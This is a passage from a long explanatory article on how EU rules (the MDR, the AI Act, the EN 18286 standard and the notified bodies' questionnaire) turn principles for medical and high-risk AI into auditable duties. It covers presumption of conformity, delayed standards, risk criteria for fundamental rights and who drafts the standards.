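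The share of melanomas among the cases also affects how often an alert is right. The better software also raises 95 false alarms, so only 45 of its 140 alerts, or 32%, are melanomas. On a test set that was half melanomas, 90% of the same software's alerts would be right. A company that reported only the 90% would be giving a figure that is correct for the test set but not for the patients the software will be used on.

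The main legal reference is section 17.2 of Annex I to the MDR, which requires manufacturers to develop software in accordance with the state of the art. Johner Institute, a consultancy, quotes the principles they must take into account, among them "risk management, including information security, verification and validation". Another question, about whether the criteria are sufficient and scientifically justified, cites the MDR's rules on clinical evaluation. Those rules are more demanding because the manufacturer's plan must specify the parameters used to determine whether the balance of benefit and risk is acceptable.

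The company would show a dated requirement (say, at least 90% sensitivity), studies of how well dermatologists do on the same task, and a test report with confidence intervals. The assessor can object that the studies are old, that general practitioners are the fairer comparison, or that 90% is too low for a cancer that kills if missed. No clause settles these points. But "state of the art" at least means the company must compare its product with something outside the company, which is harder to rig than a target it invented.

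### Devices that keep learning

Some software could keep learning after it is sold, adjusting its model with data from new patients. Team-NB and IG-NB state that notified bodies do not currently consider devices built on such models "certifiable". They reason that a manufacturer must validate software before selling it, but learning generally changes how a device performs, so the device may drift from the version that the notified body assessed. A large enough change may count as significant and need a new conformity assessment. The associations add that, in practice, manufacturers have struggled to prove conformity for these devices.

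The exception covers manufacturers that take measures to keep the device operating safely within the validation described in its technical documentation. The associations give no examples, but a plausible one is software that adjusts a single setting for each patient within limits the manufacturer tested in advance. Another might be software that checks itself against a fixed set of cases after every update and returns to the certified version if its score falls. The notified body decides case by case whether such measures are enough.

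A manufacturer can still retrain a model in-house, test the new version and release it through the usual change process. Bayern Innovativ advises small firms to ask whether they need a model that keeps learning after release, and to make sure they can always identify which version is in use.

The EU also has a counterpart to the American change control plan. RAPS reports that, under MDCG guidance on AI devices, a modification does not count as a change to the certified device if the manufacturer specified it in advance and the notified body assessed it at the outset. This is much less useful for a model that will change in ways nobody can specify in advance than for one with a defined update planned.

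The questionnaire's position against self-learning devices is among its firmest, but the MDR does not ban them. The position is a shared interpretation of general rules by the notified bodies, which issue the certificates. A manufacturer who disagrees can apply to another notified body, but must disclose the refusal and may well meet the same view, so in practice the position affects that manufacturer much as a legal ban would.

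### Whether the questions create duties

The MDR already contains most of what an auditable duty needs. The manufacturer owes the duty, its technical documentation is the evidence, and the notified body examines that evidence and refuses a certificate if the manufacturer fails. The criterion is the weak part, because "acceptable" risk and "state of the art" could each cover many different products. The questionnaire mainly improves the evidence, by turning "representative data" into tables, comparisons and risk entries that an assessor can ask for. It helps less with the criterion, since an assessor with all the right documents still has to decide whether a figure such as 4% is enough.

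There are good reasons to doubt that even this turns principles into duties. The associations explicitly make no claim that their requirements are complete or mandatory. Because the requirements apply only to processes, a company with excellent procedures could answer well and still have a mediocre model. Many of the cited standards also predate modern medical AI or do not address it; EN 62304, the software life-cycle standard, dates from 2006.

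The point about standards needs some qualification, because the paper also cites BS/AAMI 34971, a guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, and ISO/IEC TS 4213, on measuring how well machine-learning classifiers perform. Both are specific, but neither is law, and the binding clauses are general. The point about processes is also a little overstated, because a question about performance in separate patient groups is hard to answer without revealing something about the product.

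Defenders of the questionnaire can argue that it does not need legal force because the MDR already binds the manufacturer and the questions only show how assessors read it. This argument is convincing for some questions. When the associations ask for thresholds that would trigger a reassessment of benefit and risk, they are close to repeating the MDR, which requires suitable indicators and threshold values in the surveillance plan. The law is vaguer on imbalanced data, but it is hard to see how a company could manage the risks of a melanoma detector without considering whose skin was in the training data. The argument fails for questions with only a slash beneath them, such as whether the company considered showing which features drove a prediction. Those questions express the associations' view of best practice, as the questionnaire's introduction acknowledges.

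In practice the distinction may matter little. According to a Bayern Innovativ guide, whose contributors included an expert from the testing company TÜV SÜD, auditors ask these questions "in this or similar form", and the product file must include documented answers to all the relevant ones. The guide used the 2021 edition of the questionnaire, and it doesn't report how often poor answers have led to a certificate being refused or withdrawn. Individual notified bodies also have their own lists. For example, the 2025 edition of BSI's *MDR Documentation Submission* has a separate section on what makers of AI devices should send.

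Manufacturers can argue for a different approach, because Team-NB accepts other routes to an equivalent level of safety and performance. But they have to persuade the same assessor who asked the question, and most will find it easier to simply answer it.

### The version for the AI Act

The 2024 questionnaire leaves out the specific requirements of the EU's AI Act. Team-NB and IG-NB (2024) promised a comprehensive revision to cover them, while noting that the Act overlaps considerably with existing rules and standards. The revision matters because devices covered by the Act must meet its requirements in addition to those of the MDR (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*).

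The new version of the questionnaire had not appeared by 30 June 2026. Team-NB (2026) still listed version 1.1, from 10 December 2024, as "active" on that date, although the list has a separate status for papers under revision. Team-NB had meanwhile updated its paper on the designation of notified bodies under the AI Act and its general guide to technical documentation. Until the new questions are published, manufacturers have to work out which of the Act's requirements the current ones cover.

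## EN 18286: a quality-management duty turned into a standard

The notified bodies' questionnaire does not yet cover the AI Act, which has its own quality-management duty in Article 17. On 14 October 2026 the European Commission cited EN 18286, a standard for that duty, in the EU's Official Journal, which gave the standard legal weight. EN 18286 is the first standard published in support of the Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*.

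Article 17 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a documented quality-management system (QMS) covering thirteen subjects, lettered (a) to (m). A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. High-risk systems include AI in many medical devices and software for uses such as hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. Providers that breach the duty can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Lawmakers have postponed the start of the high-risk rules to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

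This is already more than a principle, because the Act specifies who owes the duty, what records must exist and the possible penalties for failing to meet it. However, it gives no criterion for judging whether a provider's procedures are good enough. Under point (d), for example, a provider needs "examination, test and validation procedures" for use before, during and after development, and must decide how often to carry them out. A procedure that said only "we test the model every six months" would arguably satisfy that wording.

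### From request to citation

The Commission asked the European standards bodies for AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act's publication, so drafting began while lawmakers were still negotiating the duty. CEN and CENELEC assigned the work to their joint technical committee, JTC 21. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, seventeen organisations could comment as partners or liaisons, including the European Trade Union Confederation and the network of national equality bodies. The consumer organisation ANEC took part from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). However, only the national standards bodies can vote.

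According to the law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, the public enquiry ran from 30 October to 27 December 2025, and anyone could comment through a national body. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that the standard was adopted on 12 July 2026 and that Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274 cited it three months later.

The text changed after the enquiry. The scope of the public draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), covers any organisation that provides AI systems. According to iTeh's catalogue entry for the later version, the standard is primarily for organisations that supply high-risk systems, and its scope no longer mentions "improvement" of the QMS. Three BSI employees described further changes in a July 2026 webinar, *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026).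 Under a new note, "provider" means the provider of a high-risk system, and their slides refer to clauses, such as 8.9 and 9.7, that were not in the October draft. Anyone moving from the draft to the final text should therefore match clauses by subject rather than by number.

Most people must buy the final text to read it, even though it has legal effects. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, and the European Commission (2024) has since acknowledged that people may request access to them, though this is slower than reading them online. The drafting process has also drawn criticism, in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, six weeks after the citation. The Commission has meanwhile proposed replacing the 2012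 regulation on European standardisation, as Adach (2026) explains for the IT industry in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*.

### What the presumption does

Until 14 October, following EN 18286 was good practice with no special legal status. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) already advertised a presumption of conformity on 23 July, although a BSI webinar two days earlier had listed the standard as "not yet cited".

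Suppose two companies sell software that screens job applicants. One follows EN 18286 and the other has built its own quality system. A national authority doubts the test procedures of both. The first company shows that it follows the relevant clauses, and the authority then has to establish either that it does not or that the law requires more. The second company has to show how its own methods satisfy the Act. CMS describes the presumption as rebuttable and says it shifts the burden of proof in favour of whoever relies on the standard.

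In the October draft, CEN-CENELEC applied the same logic to the Act's requirements for the AI system itself. A provider may meet them through cited standards, common specifications (technical rules that the Commission adopts itself) or another solution. If it chooses another solution, it must justify its measures and hold "objective evidence" that they meet each requirement.

The FDA made ISO 13485 compulsory, but the EU lets companies choose whether to follow EN 18286. The Commission can also withdraw the presumption of conformity, which lasts only while the standard's reference stays in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC therefore warned users of the draft to check the Journal's list often.

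Under Article 40 of the Act, a provider that conforms to EN 18286 gets the presumption of conformity even without a certificate, though certification may well be good evidence that it conforms. In their webinar, Naderi and colleagues described certification to the standard as one potential avenue to presumed conformity. BSI sells this certification, along with copies of the standard and training on it.

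### What Annex ZA covers and leaves out

Each harmonised standard has an annex, by convention called Annex ZA, that pairs each legal point the standard covers with the clauses meant to satisfy it. The October draft paired them as follows.

| Point of the AI Act | Subject | Clauses in the October 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Article 17(1), first sentence | Having a QMS | 4.1 to 4.4, 5.1, 5.3 |
| 17(1)(a) | Compliance strategy, including changes to the system | 4.4, 9.3.1 to 9.3.3 |
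| 17(1)(b) | Design and its verification | 8.3.1, 8.3.2 |
| 17(1)(c) | Development, quality control and quality assurance | 8.4 |
| 17(1)(d) | Examination, test and validation procedures | 8.4 |
| 17(1)(e) | Technical specifications applied | 4.4 |
| 17(1)(f) | Data management | 8.5 |
| 17(1)(g) | Risk management system | 8.1, on a condition |
| 17(1)(h) | Post-market monitoring | 9.4 |
| 17(1)(i) | Reporting serious incidents | 9.5 |
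| 17(1)(j) | Communication with authorities and others | 7.3 |
| 17(1)(k) | Record-keeping | 4.5, 8.7 |
| 17(1)(l) | Resources and supply | 7.1, 9.2 |
| 17(1)(m) | Accountability of management and staff | 5.3 |
| 17(2) | Proportionality to the provider's size | Not covered |
| Article 11(1), first sentence | Technical documentation | 8.7.1 |
| Article 72 | Post-market monitoring | 9.4 |

The condition on point (g) is that the provider uses a risk management system that complies with Article 9. EN 18286 does not describe such a system in any detail, and the standard that should, EN 18228, was not ready when the Commission cited EN 18286. So a provider can follow every clause of EN 18286 and still have to prove, without the help of a standard, that its risk management is adequate. This is a large gap for a product whose safety depends on identifying the right risks.

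Article 17(2) lets a provider scale its quality system to its size, as long as it keeps the rigour and level of protection that the Act requires. The standard's introduction mentions this, but Annex ZA marks Article 17(2) as "not covered". A start-up that merges two procedures because it has six employees can therefore rely on the Act for permission, but gets no presumption that its simplified system complies.

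The clauses that the table lists for point (a) end at 9.3.3, so they also leave out clause 9.3.4, on changes that a provider plans in advance. That clause describes something that closely resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plan, but almost everything in it is optional. A company could use it as a model for its own plan, but under the draft, following it would not have given the company a presumption of conformity.

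Even in the clauses that Annex ZA lists, only sentences with "shall" are requirements, while those with "should" are recommendations. The draft recommends that providers consider consulting interested parties about fundamental rights. In the example beneath that recommendation, on AI for recruiting or managing workers, the drafters call it "essential" to consult workers and their representatives. A provider of hiring software could still skip that consultation and conform to the clause.

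### The puzzle in Article 40

Article 40 creates the presumption, but it refers to the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which cover the AI system itself, such as its risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Article 17 is in Section 3, among the obligations of providers. The European Commission's standardisation request also tied the presumption to "the essential requirements set out in Articles 9 to 15".

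Only one point in the table, on technical documentation under Article 11(1), falls within that range. On a literal reading, a company that follows EN 18286 gets a presumption only about its technical file. The draft has the same tension, since its definitions place the essential requirements in Section 2, while the heading of Annex ZA applies that term to a list made up mostly of points from Article 17.

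There are good reasons to read Article 40 more broadly. The Commission requested a standard on quality management and then cited it under the Act, which would achieve very little if the presumption covered only one sentence of Article 11. CMS and BSI both assume that the presumption covers Article 17. But the Commission cannot extend a statute by citing a standard, and a court may apply the text as written. No court has ruled on this, since the high-risk duties do not yet apply.

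If the literal reading is right, the practical consequences are moderate. EN 18286 would still be the most detailed account of what Article 17 requires, and assessors would probably use it. But a provider in a dispute would lose the shift in the burden of proof, which was its reason for following the standard.

### Who picks the number

Point (d) on testing shows how far the standard supplies the missing criterion. For this point, Annex ZA refers to clause 8.4. The October draft of that clause distinguishes verification, in which the provider checks that the system meets its specifications, from validation, in which the provider checks that those specifications are adequate for the intended purpose.

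Before starting on clause 8.4, a provider should have turned the law into requirements for its own product. Clause 8.3 requires these to be complete, unambiguous and possible to check. For verification, the provider then writes test plans suited to the intended purpose and to foreseeable misuse. The plans must be reproducible and in line with best practice, and they must contain "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. The provider keeps written evidence of the results, its conclusions and any action it had to take. Validation has similar rules, except that the alternative to numerical limits or ranges need only be "suitable", not also "verifiable". The provider must finish validation before release, even for a modification too small to require a new conformity assessment, and it decides how often to repeat it.

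Suppose the hiring-software company compares its product with a panel of experienced recruiters. It decides that the software must forward at least 85% of the applicants whom the panel considers qualified, and that the rates for men and women may differ by at most five percentage points. Its test set contains 200 qualified men and 200 qualified women. The software forwards 178 of the men (89%) and 170 of the women (85%). The overall rate is 87% and the gap is four points, so the product meets both limits.

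An auditor working from the draft could find several faults in a file like this. One requirement might have no limit, or a limit nobody can verify, such as "performs satisfactorily". The company might have tested only CVs in English although it sells the software in France, so the test does not suit the intended purpose. It might not have recorded the test conditions, so nobody could repeat the test. It might have failed to meet a limit and released the product without recording any action, or shipped an update without validating it. An auditor can establish each of these failings from documents, and two competent auditors would probably agree about them.

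It is much harder to object that 85% is too low. Under the draft, the company needs a limit and a reason to think it suitable, but the auditor has no minimum to compare it with. With this limit, 60 of the 400 qualified applicants could lose their chance of an interview and the company's test procedure would still conform. The auditor would have to argue from elsewhere in the Act, for example from Article 15, which requires an appropriate level of accuracy. The draft refers to a companion standard on accuracy for further information only, because CEN-CENELEC listed no normative references (documents that users of a standard must also apply).

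The five-point limit also ignores sampling error. With 200 people in each group, a measured gap of four points has a 95% confidence interval running from about three points in women's favour to eleven in men's. If the measured gap stayed at four points, the company would need roughly 8,700 qualified applicants of each sex to rule out a true gap above five. CEN-CENELEC's draft has no rule on subgroup size like the one in the FDA's imaging-software regulation, so the auditor would have to argue that a limit that ignores sampling error is not "suitable" or does not follow best practice. That argument is strong, but the company can dispute it.

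The company could also lower its limit after a bad result. If the software had passed on only 82% of qualified applicants, someone might have changed the limit in the plan to 80%. The draft doesn't forbid this, but its document control rules require providers to review and approve such changes and keep track of revisions, so an auditor should be able to see that the limit changed and when. The auditor can ask for the reason and judge whether the new limit still suits the purpose.

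Clause 9.5 requires providers to report serious incidents by fixed deadlines. They have ten days to report a death that their system may have caused, two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and fifteen days for other serious incidents. The standard repeats these deadlines from the Act, so once a provider has accepted that its system may be to blame, an auditor only has to compare dates.

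### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

Many companies already hold an AI governance certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard from 2023. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation governs how it develops or uses AI. An outside certifier audits that system and issues the certificate.

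An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is about the organisation. Naderi and colleagues distinguish between whether an organisation governs AI responsibly and whether a provider's quality system ensures that each of its AI systems complies with the Act throughout its life. A company could govern AI responsibly and still have a product that doesn't comply. ISO/IEC 42001 also lets an organisation choose its controls, as long as it justifies what it leaves out. This flexibility suits a standard meant for banks, hospitals and software houses, but a provider cannot opt out of parts of Article 17.

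Following ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity because the Commission has not cited it under the Act. The lack of a citation reflects gaps between the standard and Article 17. In BSI's comparison, ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover Article 17's requirements for a regulatory compliance strategy, serious incident reporting, or communication with authorities and notified bodies. Its design and testing requirements apply to processes, whereas Article 17 needs evidence for each AI system. Where Article 17 requires post-market monitoring, the standard has an evaluation of the organisation's own performance.

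The two standards still overlap a good deal. Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap as high for management responsibility, planning, support, documents and reviews, and weakest for product controls. BSI has an interest in selling both certificates, but the draft supports their assessment. CEN-CENELEC adapted its clauses on management commitment, quality policy and quality objectives from ISO/IEC 42001, and copied one on documenting failures word for word. The parts of the voluntary text that entered the harmonised standard therefore mostly concern how managers behave.

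ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. Certifiers must use auditors who are competent in AI and allow enough audit time for the client's size and the complexity of its AI work. The general standard prohibits them from certifying a management system on which they have recently advised, and from letting clients use the certification mark in a way that suggests a product has been certified. These rules make certificates from different certifiers more likely to mean the same thing. They do not widen what a certificate covers, so even an excellent ISO/IEC 42001 audit may not show whether the software that rejected a job applicant is accurate.

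### Regulating the management instead of the product

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer named this approach in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). They distinguished rules by the stage at which a regulator intervenes. A regulator can prescribe a technology, such as a particular chimney filter, or a result, such as a maximum level of pollution. Under management-based regulation, it requires companies to analyse their own risks, write a plan and follow it. One of their main examples is food safety rules under which a factory identifies the points where contamination could occur and sets its own limits at each one.

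Coglianese and Lazer argued that the third approach suits industries where companies differ too much for one technology to work for them all and where regulators find results hard to measure. Companies know more about their own processes than a regulator does, so the regulator makes them use that knowledge. High-risk AI fits this description. No single error limit would suit exam proctoring, credit scoring and the control of a water network, and many of the harms, such as an unfair rejection, leave nothing an inspector could measure.

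One objection is that auditors end up inspecting paperwork. A company may write an excellent plan and not follow it, or follow a plan that demands little. For example, the French company PIP filled breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone while the notified body TÜV Rheinland certified its quality system. The auditors announced their visits in advance, and the company hid the evidence beforehand. The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) now requires unannounced audits, partly in response.

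There is some evidence that requiring companies to write plans can also reduce pollution. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear studied American states that made factories plan how to reduce their use of toxic chemicals. Factories in those states cut their toxic releases more than factories elsewhere, but only for about the first six years. That result fits the idea that a company gains most when it first examines a problem and less when it updates the same document each year. The comparison with AI is loose, because a factory can weigh its waste and publish the figure, whereas a provider of hiring software has no equivalent agreed measure.

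Defenders of EN 18286 can also point out that it requires more than a plan. Clauses 8 and 9 of the draft apply to each AI system, so an auditor sees actual test results next to the limits the company chose, and a falsified result is much easier to punish than a vague promise. Article 15 adds some outside pressure by requiring providers to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. Buyers can then compare products, and a company that settles for 85% may lose sales to one that reaches 95%. This pressure protects people less well if they never see the instructions. An employer who wants a short list quickly may not mind that the software overlooks some good candidates, and the rejected applicants will not know that it did.

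An outside review of the limit would answer more of the objection. Under an FDA-authorised change control plan, the manufacturer also proposes the limit, but the agency can reject it before any update is released. EN 18286 has no equivalent step, so whether anyone outside the company questions the limit before release depends on who carries out the conformity assessment. For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, the provider does that itself. The October draft also lets the provider define, for a product already in use, what counts as a breach of its quality objectives and how far performance may drift before it has to act.

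## The AI Act standards that were not ready in time

EN 18286 covers one of the ten areas in which the European Commission asked for standards to support the AI Act. The other nine are risk management, dataset governance and quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. Most of these concern the AI system itself, so a provider would look to those standards for a test of its product as well as its procedures.

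In 2025 the Commission replaced its original request of May 2023 with a version that matched the Act as lawmakers had finally passed it.

### How the drafts fell behind

Existing international standards were less useful to the committee, JTC 21, than it might have hoped. ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable partly because, in the European Commission's view, it treats risk differently from the Act. The standard deals largely with risks to an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act deals with harm to other people. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), published by the European trade union confederation, ETUC, reported that JTC 21 also declined to develop two key standards jointly with the international bodies ISO and IEC. The committee therefore had to write much of the material itself.

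In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts. They used a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC, under which a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the structure and scope of the standards, and how the standards fitted together.

On 30 September 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC stopped registering new AI projects outside the Commission's request, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Two weeks later they adopted the emergency measures described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts before the working groups gave final comments. If the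 public enquiry on a draft went well, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the usual formal vote. The boards wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

If the vote is skipped, the committee would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next edition, so a serious fault found at the enquiry could be published first and corrected later. The boards' decision allows this but does not require it, and the text of EN 18286 did change after its enquiry.

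At a meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, the Commission pressed the committee to deliver the "long-overdue standards", according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. The committee expected to send the risk-management draft out for enquiry soon, but the enquiry version is dated May 2026. The logging draft, the first part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, reached enquiry on 28 May 2026. Its catalogue entry lists February 2025 as the due date for enquiry and 30 May 2027 as the publication date.

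The table below combines these dates with two lists of the committee's projects from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official site for standards and quality.

| Area | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry draft, May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry opened May 2026; publication listed for May 2027 |
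| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development on the 2026 list |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development on the 2026 list |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | In development on the 2025 list |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development on the 2026 list |
| Accuracy and robustness | Planned in 2025 as prEN 18229-2, a number that now belongs to transparency; prEN 18281 covers the accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 in development on the 2026 list |
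| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development on the 2026 list |

A provider that follows either the risk-management draft or the logging draft must also apply the other, so nobody can fully conform to either until the committee has finished both. The risk-management draft still cites the logging draft by an old title, from when the logging draft also covered transparency and human oversight.

### New dates for the high-risk duties

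The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of changes to the EU's digital rules, as ETUC reported. Parliament and the Council adopted the part on AI as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline.

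The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the first group, a delay of sixteen months, and 2 August 2028 for the second, a delay of twelve months. In the regulation's preamble, lawmakers blame the late standards, the lack of common specifications and other guidance, and member states' slowness in setting up the authorities and assessment bodies the Act needs. So some delay might have been necessary even if every standard had arrived on time.

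The case for the delay is that without it, companies would have had to show compliance with very general requirements, with no standard to follow and few assessors to ask. The case against is that the Act never made standards compulsory, and medical-device makers already answer notified bodies' questions about imbalanced data without a dedicated standard. However, those makers can discuss such questions with an established assessor, while a provider of hiring software would mostly have had to judge its own compliance.

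The delay also lets more systems qualify for an exemption. The high-risk rules generally do not cover a type of system that was already on the market when they began to apply, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Lawmakers clarified in 2026 that the relevant date is when the provider sold the first unit. A company that sells its hiring software to one private employer in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design to others without meeting the high-risk rules. Frequent updates may eventually bring such a product under the rules, but the company decides when to make a significant change.

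Companies with experts on the committee therefore stood to gain from its delays. Outsiders cannot tell whether this affected the pace of the work, because the minutes are confidential. The duties will now begin on fixed dates, even if the standards are late again. The Commission must also now request further standards to help companies comply with the Act and EU product laws at the same time, which adds to the backlog.

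### An acceptable risk to a right

Some of the requested standards, such as the one on logging, are much easier to write than others. Under the logging draft, a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. An auditor of hiring software could submit twenty CVs and look for twenty entries in the log. The draft also links the storage period to the possible harm. If the harm would be irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until somebody could identify the harm and trace it to its source. Providers and auditors could disagree about how long that is, but their disagreement would be about a fact, such as how soon a rejected applicant could discover a pattern of discrimination.

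The Act requires providers to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until the remaining "residual risk" is acceptable, but it does not define "acceptable". The risk-management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for accepting risks but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

The drafters define risk by the likelihood and severity of harm, and they count interference with fundamental rights as harm. Suppose a company finds that its hiring software forwards 85% of qualified applicants under 50 but 80% of those over 50. If 2,000 qualified older applicants apply in a year, about 100 of them lose a chance of an interview because of the gap. The company puts the probability of harm at 5%, rates the severity as moderate, and applies its own rule that a moderate harm is acceptable below 10%.

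An auditor can check that the rule is in writing, that the company adopted it before testing, and that the arithmetic is right. More evidence might settle whether a storage period is too short, but it would not settle whether 10% is too high, because that disagreement is about how much unequal treatment an employer may impose on applicants.

European courts normally judge an interference with a right by asking whether it has a legitimate aim, whether it is necessary and proportionate, and whether it leaves the essence of the right intact, rather than by weighing probability and severity in this way. Lawmakers reasoned like this in the 2026 regulation when they banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. They accepted that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but defended it as narrow and proportionate.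 A judge looking at the hiring software would probably ask why older applicants do worse and whether the company could have chosen a fairer design. A gap of two points could be unlawful if the company could easily have removed it, while a larger gap might be justified.

Annex C of the draft covers fundamental rights, including how to set criteria for accepting interference with them. But the annex is informative, so a provider can conform to the standard without following it.

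The approach has a respectable precedent in the medical-device standard ISO 14971, which also makes manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk instead of specifying them. The analogy is weaker for hiring, though. A patient who accepts a device's risks usually also gets its benefits, so the manufacturer weighs gains and losses for the same person. With hiring software, the employer gets most of the benefit and rejected applicants bear most of the risk.

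A standard with fixed levels would also be a problem, because a private committee would decide how much interference with a right Europeans must tolerate. Before lawmakers had finished the Act, Galvagna (2023) argued in *Inclusive AI governance* that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. The risk-management draft partly avoids that objection by leaving the decision to the provider, but the provider has an obvious interest in the outcome.

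The committee could make the requirement easier to check without choosing a number. For example, it could require the provider to record which fairer designs it considered, how each performed and why it rejected them. A court would ask for something similar, and an auditor could check whether the records exist and whether the reasons are sound. The Commission's review may lead the committee toward this approach, because the Commission plans to use the same checklist for the final standards, and criteria that each provider sets for itself are hard to reconcile with the rule against arbitrary choices.

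### When the Commission may write the criteria itself

Lawmakers gave the Commission a fallback in Article 41 of the Act. It can adopt common specifications, which carry the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. It must first have asked the European standards bodies for a standard, and then one of the following must be true:

- None of the bodies accepted the request.
- They did not deliver the standard by the deadline.
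- The standard deals inadequately with fundamental rights.
- The standard does not comply with the request.

A further condition for adopting common specifications is that the Official Journal contains no reference to a harmonised standard covering the requirements in question, and the Commission does not expect to publish such a reference within a reasonable period. Once it publishes one, it must repeal the common specifications that cover the same requirements.

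The missed deadlines appear to satisfy one of the conditions on the list. It is less clear whether the condition about a reasonable period is met. The 2026 delay probably made it harder to meet, because a standard arriving in mid-2027 would now be in time for the first group of duties. The preamble to the 2026 regulation nevertheless lists common specifications among the aids that should be ready in good time.

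In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission wrote that it was not planning common specifications at that stage. It preferred to support JTC 21 and might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if the finished standards did not meet the Act's requirements.

The condition on fundamental rights could matter a good deal for risk management. If the Commission concluded that criteria set by providers protect applicants too weakly, it could decline to cite the standard and write its own rules, known as common specifications. This would be much harder after citation, because the Commission would first have to withdraw the reference. Common specifications would be free to read, and national governments would have a say in them through the committee that examines such measures. The officials drafting them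 would still have to decide how large a gap between older and younger applicants is acceptable, or find a way to avoid deciding.

### Who gets to write the criteria

Because the provider can set its own limits, it matters more who drafts the rules on how to set them. When the European Ombudsman opened the inquiry that led to the Commission's reply, she said in *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* that the standards bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights.

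The inquiry followed a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying. In January 2025 the group had published a count of JTC 21's members, which Euronews (2025) reported. Of the 143 members, 55% represented companies (54 members) or consultancies (24), and 9% represented civil society. Almost a quarter of the corporate representatives came from US companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM.

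The European Commission instead cites a 2025 survey in which a JTC 21 task group found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of its experts. The two counts may differ partly because Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with companies, while some consultants may have described themselves as independent in the survey. Outsiders cannot check this, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the committee's code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations.

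A head count is a rough measure of influence, because only national bodies vote and a small-business association chairs the working group responsible for the risk-management and quality-management standards. The Commission argues that the work needs technical experts from industry and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also funds participation by other groups. The consumer organisation ANEC, for example, receives an average of about €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, including AI. But the Commission concedes that such organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process. The emergency drafting group may have made this worse, since it drew only on experts who were already active.

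CEN and CENELEC reply that JTC 21 has brought together the widest range of participants ever involved in European AI standards, including small firms, academics and NGOs. They also say that their boards consulted the stakeholder organisations before taking the emergency measures, and that anyone can still comment on every draft at the enquiry stage. This is a fair answer to the charge that the drafts are secret, but a weaker one to the complaint about who wrote them. Drafts are also for sale, but the free sample of the risk-management draft ends among the definitions, before the clause on criteria and the annex on fundamental rights.

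Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice are central to the legal side of the dispute. The first, *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14), began when an Irish builder sued a supplier over stone that had cracked a building in Dublin. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether the EU court could interpret the European standard for such stone. In 2016 the EU court held that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Official Journal has published its reference, even though a private body wrote it. The judges relied partly on the Commission's duty to monitor the drafting in detail and to check the result.

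In the second case, *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know* (C-588/21 P), two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, including some on toy safety. The Commission refused because it wanted to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the court ruled for the organisations because people must be able to read the law that applies to them.

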